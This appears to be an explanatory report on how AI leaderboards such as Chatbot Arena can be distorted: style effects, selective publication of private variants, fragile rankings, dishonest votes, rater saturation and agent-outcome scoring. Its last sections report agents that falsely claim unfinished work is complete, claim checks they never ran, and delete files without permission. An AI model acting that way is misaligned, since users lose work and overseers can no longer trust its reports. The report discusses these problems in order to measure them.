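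If uncertainty drives the effect, prompt difficulty should matter too, but the evidence is mostly changes in rank. In 2024, controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th on hard prompts and from 6th to 11th overall, while Grok-2 mini fell further overall than on hard prompts. On Compar:IA, bold text had a larger effect for questions about law and health than for those about education. That might reflect how hard the answers are to check, but the effect was also large for coding, where users can run the code. The estimates for individual subjects are imprecise.

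Experts seem less swayed than general users by the number of citations in an answer. On *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, the number of citations had a weight of 0.039, compared with 0.209 on a general search arena. The researchers favoured citations that supported the text and marked down those that were irrelevant or contradicted it, whereas general users preferred more citations even when they didn't support the claims. But the two arenas also had different questions, and *SciArena* removed most formatting before voting.

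*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that when human annotators called a comparison a tie and an AI judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A constant preference for length would also decide many ties, so this doesn't show that the judges relied on length more in close cases. Smaller judges didn't always rely on length more than larger ones. Llama-3.3-70B favoured longer answers more than people did, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did.

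## Selection and fragile orderings when gaps are small

Like style, luck in which votes come in can decide the order of closely matched models. So can a developer's choice of which version to publish, or a few odd or dishonest votes. These matter little when the better model leads by 200 points, but any of them could outweigh the 7 points that separated first from second on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November.

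### The best of ten identical models

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model under different names and publishes only the highest score. The copies' scores differ only by chance. The standard error measures this variation and is about half the margin of a 95% interval. The probability that all ten scores fall less than x standard errors above the true score is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% when x = 1.50, so the published score has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

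A score's standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, that is about 11 points. The table shows the average gain for two round values.

| Identical copies tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 10 points | Gain if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
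| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

Going from 10 copies to 50 adds less than half again to the gain, while halving the standard error halves it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were in a position to do something similar. A developer could see how each of its unreleased variants scored and did not have to publish the ones that did badly. In battles sampled between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

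The researchers then tried it on the live site. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so their scores differed by no more than expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the best score benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is more than chance would usually produce, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

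The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty, which are hard to reconcile. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the formula above gives a similar 14. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a developer would need scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Chance produces a standard deviation of only 11 points with 1,000 votes, so nearly all of such a gain would come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

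Arena considers the gain from choosing the best of several variants a good thing, because the site is helping developers find their best models. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is also 10, the highest-scoring of ten will look about 22 points better than the average variant. Half of that gap will be a real difference in voters' preference, which may not reflect capability. A developer who uses votes to choose among 27 equally capable variants will tend to pick the one whose length, formatting and tone voters like most.

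The part of the gain due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the first 1,000 votes put a score 15 points too high and stay in the record, the error falls to about 5 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.5 after 9,000.

### Unequal exposure, and what Arena changed

Arena also showed some developers' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Extra battles narrow the confidence interval around a model's score and can give its developer more user prompts to learn from.

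To estimate the value of such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of training data. Without arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts. With 70% arena data, it won 49.9%, a gain of about 200 Elo points. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so they don't show what would happen with human voters. Still, the experiment shows that training on arena prompts can greatly improve results on similar prompts without improving general knowledge.

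Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and criticised the paper for implying 8.8%. The underlying counts are close. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and other models with public weights received 29.7%, a total of 38.6%.

Arena has since changed several rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between frequently shown models, which widened the confidence intervals, according to Arena's changelog. Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Its reply had proposed such a label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel.

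Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a few private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's policy still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. The preliminary label reduces the benefit of a lucky score, but developers can still select variants for whatever voters like.

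### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, but the model on the LMArena leaderboard was a version that people could not download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1,417, which ranked second, and attributed it to an "experimental chat version".

Arena responded in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human preferences. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Style control lowered the experimental version from second place to fifth. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena tested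 it.

Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the difference. Tone may explain more of it, since style control did not measure tone, and the experimental version may also have been better at conversation. The 30-place difference in rank also exaggerates the gap, because many of the models ranked between the two versions had nearly the same score.

The experimental version's rank probably had little to do with chance, unlike the lucky copy's in the earlier example. Fresh votes would have confirmed its score, but that score still would not have described the released model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

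Arena now requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### How few votes can decide first place

Close rankings can also depend on a few votes. Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

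Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved first place from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

Such votes have a large effect because the Bradley-Terry fit responds most to surprising results. If a model should win 90% of its battles against some opponent, one loss lowers its score nine times as much as one win raises it. For a model with 5,000 battles, removing one such loss raises its score by roughly 0.16 points. Removing two would change the leader only if the top two models were within about a third of a point, which is effectively a tie. Overturning a 7-point lead would require removing about 45.

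The researchers ran the same test on other arenas and on two sports.

| Data | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
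| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, the most robust of the AI rankings, uses 80 carefully designed questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions and the expert annotators made it robust. However, it compares only six models, so a wide gap at the top could also explain the result. Expert judgment can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also far more robust than Chatbot Arena when AI models did the judging. The basketball ranking was almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena even though the score decides every game, so a fragile ranking doesn't by itself show that the raters are poor.

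In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to adding and reversing votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they found that reversing 3 votes, removing 5, or adding 9 was enough to change the leader. These numbers are upper limits on how many votes are needed, because the search can miss a smaller set, such as the two votes that Huang and colleagues found.

A stricter test required two models to swap places and end up with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place, it took 19 removals instead of 2, or 12 reversals instead of 1. Much of the fragility therefore concerns models that readers should already regard as tied. Arena treats two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. Still, 12 reversed votes are a very small share of 57,477.

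All these figures are worst cases, because the researchers chose the votes knowing how each one would affect the ranking. Thirty random changes hardly affected the order of the 64 models. Reversing the 30 most influential votes they could find swapped about 15 of the 2,016 pairs.

Deleting a whole model had a broader effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its battles, which made up 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, by up to ten places. Arena avoids the worst of this by keeping retired models' battles in the calculation, but those battles can become out of date. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of tasks changed, and retiring one of them halfway through changed the order of the others.

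### Dishonest votes

Someone can promote a model with ordinary false votes, without having to find influential ones. Each extra win over an evenly matched opponent raises a model's score by about 347/n points, where n is the number of votes it already has. To gain 7 points, a model with 4,000 votes needs about 80 extra wins, and one with 80,000 votes needs about 1,600. The number needed is proportional to the gap, so closing a 70-point gap would take about ten times as many. These estimates ignore filters and changes in how Arena weights battles.

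Published estimates are similar in size. Min and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top rankings. Careless votes do much less damage than targeted ones. Zhao and colleagues, cited in the same paper, replaced 10% of votes with random choices, which moved two models by up to five places.

Hiding the models' names is the first defence against dishonest voters, who have to know which answer to favour. But Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an answer. They proposed requiring users to authenticate, limiting how often each person can vote, and screening for malicious votes.

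Arena's filters remove less than 4% of votes for trying to reveal a model's identity and about 10% for repeating common prompts. Arena added the filter for arbitrary voters in September 2025. When it applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed. This suggests that the newly removed votes had not distorted the order much, but it doesn't show how many dishonest votes the filters miss. Dishonest votes also become harder to detect as the gaps between models shrink, because fewer are needed to change the order and they leave less of a pattern.

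### The same problems with perfect raters

Selection, fragile rankings and dishonest votes can all occur without rater saturation. Even if every honest voter always picked the better answer, two close models would each win on some prompts. Their scores would therefore depend on which prompts came in, and a developer could still submit ten copies of a model and publish only the highest score. Perfect raters couldn't prevent other people from casting false votes, or tell that Meta had released a different model from the one they were judging. They would, however, have given the experimental version no credit for style alone.

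Saturation makes these problems worse because it shrinks the gap between models while the standard error stays about the same, so a smaller distortion can reverse their order. In the next table, the stronger of two models has a true lead of 50 points, and each score has a standard error of 10. The last column shows what happens when the weaker model's developer tests ten identical copies and publishes the best score.

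| Raters' discrimination (γ) | Apparent gap | Chance the weaker model ranks higher, one entry each | Chance when its developer publishes the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 12.5 points | 19% | 60% |

Selection almost never reverses the order when raters discriminate fully. If their discrimination falls to a quarter of that level, the weaker model is more likely than not to rank higher, and about a quarter as many false votes are enough to close the gap.

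## Ways to detect and restore lost discrimination

Arena operators can't tell from scores alone that raters have stopped seeing differences between answers, because closer models and less discerning raters produce the same votes. They need extra data, such as a second vote on the same answers or votes on a pair where the better answer is known. These tests can show whether votes have become guesses, follow style or still track quality.

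### Testing the raters

The simplest test is to show a rater the same two answers twice, weeks apart and with the sides swapped. If the rater picks answer A with probability p each time, the two votes match with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% for a rater who guesses and 82% for one who picks the same answer nine times out of ten. The test is most useful when votes split evenly between two models, because a high match rate then shows that raters aren't guessing.

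However, a rater's consistency doesn't show what they are responding to. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice whenever they see the same pair. Agreement between raters has the same weakness, since people who all like confident prose will agree with each other. Comparing the two measures still helps, as it did with wine judges, because raters who repeat their own votes but often disagree with each other must differ in taste or knowledge.

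Planted pairs directly measure how well raters can tell a sound answer from a flawed one. The experimenter copies a sound answer and puts one error in the copy, such as a wrong dose or a faulty line of code, keeping the length and layout the same. The share of votes for the sound answer shows how well raters notice that kind of error. If raters choose the sound answer 60% of the time, about 200 votes give an 80% chance of detecting that they aren't guessing. To measure how much style affects votes, the experimenter keeps the substance fixed and adds headings or bold text to one copy.

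Planted pairs can also show whether raters are saturated or the models have converged. In both cases, raters guess when they compare the models' real answers, but only saturated raters would miss the planted errors too. It is hard to make the errors subtle enough, because someone has to know about an error to plant it, and such errors may be easier to spot than the ones a frontier model makes. Real errors that a test program or a specialist found later would work better.

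A ranking site can check whether discrimination shifts over time by keeping pairs of fixed models in circulation and tracking how often the stronger one wins the decisive votes. On Chatbot Arena, that share stayed flat in 2024. The site can also use fixed models to correct for voters' rising standards. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in harshness from pairs of other models and removed it from the verdicts on a given model. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

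But an old reference pair tests discrimination only at the old level of quality. Voters may easily tell two models from 2024 apart and still see no difference between two from 2026. A site would have to add current models to its reference pairs every few months and keep those models running past their normal retirement.

| Test | Votes are guesses | Votes follow style | Votes track quality |
|---|---|---|---|
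| Same rater votes twice on a pair | About 50% of votes match | Well above 50% match | Well above 50% match |
| Different raters vote on a pair | About 50% agree | Above 50%, if they like the same style | Above 50%, if they value the same things |
| Planted error, same style | Sound answer wins about 50% | Sound answer wins about 50% | Sound answer wins well above 50% |
| Same substance, more formatting | Formatted answer wins about 50% | Formatted answer usually wins or usually loses | Formatted answer wins about 50% |
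| Unchanged pair over time | Stronger model's share drifts to 50% | Share drifts towards the model with the favoured style | Share stays flat |

Real votes will usually reflect both soundness and formatting. Raters might pick the sound answer 65% of the time and the formatted one 60% of the time. The ranking of two models would then depend on how much they differ in soundness and how much they differ in formatting.

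### Weighting raters by discrimination

If raters differ in how well they discriminate, an arena can give the better ones more weight. Xu and colleagues do this for AI judges by giving each judge k its own discrimination:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j))

The votes determine only the products of γ and the quality gaps, so the researchers fix the scale by convention, requiring the scores to sum to zero and the γ values to have a geometric mean of 1. Every γ must also be positive, because otherwise reversing the sign of every score and every γ would predict the same votes but turn the ranking upside down. At least two models must differ in quality, because judges would split evenly between equally good models whatever the judges' discrimination.

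The fitting program looks for the scores and γ values that make the recorded votes most probable, without using any correct answers. It repeatedly compares the win rate in each judge's votes on a pair of models with the rate that the current values predict. It then moves the two models' scores in proportion to the difference times the judge's γ, so judges who discriminate poorly have little influence. It also raises γ for judges who pick higher-scoring models more often than predicted and lowers it for judges who pick them less often.

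The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes that all judges discriminate equally well, and extra votes can't correct the resulting error. Suppose half the votes come from a judge with discrimination γ = 2 and half from one with γ = 0.5. When two systems are 100 points apart, the judges pick the stronger one 76% and 57% of the time. Together they pick it 66.6% of the time, which the ordinary model converts to a gap of 120 points. By the same calculation, a true gap of 400 points is estimated as 338. After about 1,400 votes on the closer pair, the 95% interval around 120 no longer includes the true gap of 100.

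Weighting can help a lot when a few good judges share a panel with many poor ones. Xu and colleagues combined votes from two stronger and six weaker judges and compared the resulting rankings with one based on all their data. Weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. The judges' γ values ranged from 0.05 to 3.5, so between closely matched models, one vote from the best judge carried as much information as several thousand from the worst. However, the reference ranking also came from the weighted model, so the comparison may have favoured weighting.

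Ten AI judges also compared answers from early Chatbot Arena battles. Weighting raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003, and each score had an uncertainty of about ±0.21. Weighting also narrowed the uncertainty intervals by 5% on average, but it shrank the range of scores by about a third, so the intervals became wider relative to the gaps between models.

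An older model called Crowd-BT treats unreliable raters differently. Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and two colleagues published it in 2013, and it suits crowd workers who may vote at random or deliberately vote wrongly. Each worker has an honesty parameter η, the chance that their vote follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model instead of reversing it:

P(worker k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i)

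A worker with η = 0.5 is guessing, but one with η near zero nearly always picks the wrong option, so the fit can still use that worker's votes by reversing them.

The two models differ most when the quality gap is large. A judge with γ = 0.5 and a worker with η = 0.755 both pick the stronger of two systems 57% of the time when the gap is 100 points. At 800 points, the judge picks it 91% of the time and the worker only 75%, because the worker reverses a quarter of the votes at any gap. Xu and colleagues argue that AI judges rarely behave like the worker and instead have trouble with fine differences. Rater saturation is also a problem with fine differences, so γ describes it better than η.

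But a single γ per judge can't represent a capability level above which the judge can no longer tell models apart. A judge that easily separates weak models may get a high γ even though its votes between the top models are close to guesses.

A more serious limit is that γ measures agreement with the fitted ranking, which may be wrong. Suppose eight of ten judges vote by length, two vote by quality, and length and quality are unrelated across the models. The fit will rank the models by length and give high γ values to the eight judges and values near zero to the other two. Weighting makes this ranking worse, because an unweighted fit would have left the two good judges with a fifth of the votes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent errors and leave shared biases to future work.

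An arena could avoid this problem by estimating each rater's γ from planted pairs instead of from agreement. A rater who finds the sound answer 75% of the time would need to judge about 30 planted pairs to be reliably distinguished from a guesser. Judging that many is practical for AI judges and paid panels, but not for people who visit an arena a few times.

### Choosing what to compare

Better pairings can get more information from the same raters. Automated benchmarks often save money by comparing every model with a single reference model, commonly a very strong or very weak one. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that a middling model works better. They tried each of 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts, with AI models as judges, and compared each resulting ranking with one that used all 231 possible pairings.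 With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the middling Gemma 3 27B as the reference, 226 of the 231 pairs came out in the same order as in the full ranking. With o3, the strongest model, as the reference, 210 did.

The strongest model makes a poor reference because it wins too often. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those results don't show which of the losers was better. A reference helps separate two models on a prompt only if they get different verdicts against it. That happened in 45% of cases with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative reference. If judges could only pick a winner, a reference exactly in the middle would reach only about 50%, because two models that both beat it would get the same verdict. o3 Mini could exceed that because these judges could also declare ties and distinguish clear wins from slight ones.

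Detecting small gaps between models still takes many prompts. When one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, a test needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting its lead. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the reference and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding a single reference where possible, for example when there are only two or three models to compare.

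A middling reference model makes more of the results informative, as an unbalanced opening does in chess, but it doesn't help the judge detect differences it would otherwise miss. The rankings matched Arena's human ranking only moderately, with Kendall's tau ranging from 0.32 when o3 was the reference to 0.58 with the best reference. If there is a hard ceiling on the quality raters can distinguish, two models above it will have the same win rate against any reference.

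### Giving raters more to see

When raters miss a difference because they can't see the evidence for it, showing them that evidence can improve their discrimination. For example, two programs may look equally good on the page when only one works. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built an arena that runs both programs before the vote. Voters can click through a generated website, play a generated game, or edit the code and run it again. The site shows the results only when both are ready, so that voters don't reward the faster model. In five months it collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models, which yielded 4,731 usable votes.

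Zhuo and colleagues also found that most AI judges matched these votes substantially better when they received the results of running the code, such as screenshots, along with the code itself. Some of that improvement was expected, because the voters had seen the code run too. The researchers excluded conversations in which no code was run, so these votes can't be used to measure how much running the code changed people's choices.

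*Computer Agent Arena* applies the same idea to agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It runs pairs of anonymous agents on matching cloud computers and has collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents. It also records aspects of the agents' behaviour, which can show why people preferred one agent to the other.

Running a program exposes the failures a user would encounter, but not security holes or bugs that appear only with unusual input. Models can also learn to pass the simple tests people run, as they did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

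Reference answers can help a great deal, as they did for the small judge in the perovskite study. But they get harder to produce as systems overtake experts, and many open-ended requests have no single right answer.

An AI system can do some of the rater's checking. It might write a critique that lists possible errors for the rater to verify. In a debate, two systems each defend one answer and attack the other, and the rater decides which answer is right. Both methods assume that a person can check a specific objection more easily than they can find it themselves. A patient who can't tell which of two answers about a drug interaction is better may still be able to check whether a quoted warning appears on the label.

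Arena's factuality ranking checks answers without involving the voter. Arena's search agents pick out the claims that can be verified on the web and estimate the chance that each is true. The answer with the higher average estimate wins, and by default this result counts for 25% of the combined score, with human votes making up the rest. Answers in text battles contained five such claims on average, and about 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. As factuality gained weight, models from OpenAI and Grok's developer tended to rise or hold steady in the ranking, while those from Anthropic and Google tended to fall or hold steady.

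The main risk is that the helper shares the errors of the system it checks, which probably happened when the same model answered and judged the perovskite questions. Arena (2026) reported that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people preferred those responses.

A helper that shares a model's blind spots can make that model appear better than an equally accurate rival. Suppose that models A and B each get 20% of questions wrong, independently of each other, and that raters can't spot the errors on their own. The helper comes from the same family as A and catches only half of A's errors, but 90% of B's. If the helper flags only one answer, raters choose the other; otherwise they choose at random. A then wins 54% of the votes and appears to lead by 28 Elo points. A helper that caught 70% of both models' errors would leave them tied. Using helpers from several developers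 should reduce the problem, but AI judges from different model families also make many of the same mistakes.

### Replacing votes with outcomes

Arena also has a leaderboard, opened in June 2026, that ranks agents by what happens when people use them for real work. Each user works with one agent, sometimes over hundreds of turns, and Arena chooses the underlying model at random (Arena, 2026). Because the choice is random, any differences in average results beyond chance come from the models and not from their users or tasks. By mid-August the leaderboard covered 49 models and nearly 1.8 million sessions (Arena, 2026).

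For each signal, Arena calculates how much better or worse a model does than the average model. In November, the overall score was the plain average of four signals, as Arena (2026) explains in its guide to the agent mode.

| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user confirms that the task is done | The user's verdict |
| Praise versus complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | The user's reactions |
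| Steerability | The user has nothing to correct, or accepts the correction | The user's corrections |
| Bash reliability | Typed computer commands run without the agent making a mistake | The computer's response and an AI judge |

Arena had to correct two of these signals within months. Until 30 September, steerability measured only how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Arena acknowledged that this gave no credit to models that needed fewer corrections, as the newest frontier models do. Suppose agent A makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 7 of them after a correction, while agent B makes 40 and fixes 32. The old method would score A at 70% and B at 80%, although A leaves 3 mistakes unfixed and B leaves 8. Arena now scores every turn it can judge, so agents get credit for getting something right the first time, and repeated corrections lower the score more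 than a single one does.

The score for computer commands had a similar flaw. It counted how many turns an agent took to recover from a failed command, so a session without failures earned no credit. On 12 October, Arena switched to counting failures per command, and many models' scores shifted. It also replaced simple rules with an AI judge that decides whether a failure was the agent's fault. The old rules had flagged correct tests as failures and missed some hidden errors, but an AI judge could bring back the problem of shared errors.

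Both original scores used only cases where something had gone wrong. A better agent has fewer of these cases, and they probably involve harder problems, so the scores could become less informative as agents improved. An outcome measure can therefore stop tracking capability even if no rater is saturated.

The corrected scores still separate strong models. In Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, from October, net improvement over the average model was 20.35% for Claude Opus 5.5, 15.15% for GPT-6 Astra, and -4.80% for the cheapest setting of GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra did much better here than on the text leaderboard, though agent work and ordinary chat require different abilities.

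Outcomes can reveal problems that raters miss in a quick vote. After an afternoon building an application with an agent, a user usually knows whether it opens, and a failed command leaves a record even if the user never notices it. But measures of task completion, praise and steerability still depend on what the user notices. Suppose agent A leaves a visible mistake in 10 of 100 tasks, while agent B leaves a visible mistake in 5 and a hidden one in 10 others. Users who confirm every task without a visible mistake will confirm 90 of A's tasks and 95 of B's, although A did 90 correctly and B only 85.

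Some agents also present incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". Its Alignment Index, which opened on 8 October, tracks such claims, along with actions the user did not authorise and false statements about what the user said or wanted. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena found that even frontier models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never made. If a user believes a false claim of success, it can raise the agent's task completion score, but it lowers the agent's standing on the Alignment Index if Arena detects it.

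Users' standards also affect the scores, because each user judges one agent against their own expectations instead of comparing two answers. Random assignment keeps comparisons fair within a period, since all the models get the same mix of users. Comparisons between periods are less reliable because users may become harder to please, and because adding a strong model raises the average, which lowers every other model's score.

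Arena also collects no signals after the session ends. A program can run perfectly during the session and lose data a month later, and a flaw in a contract may not matter until someone disputes it. Tracking the work for longer would catch more of these failures, but by then newer models might have replaced the ones that did the work.
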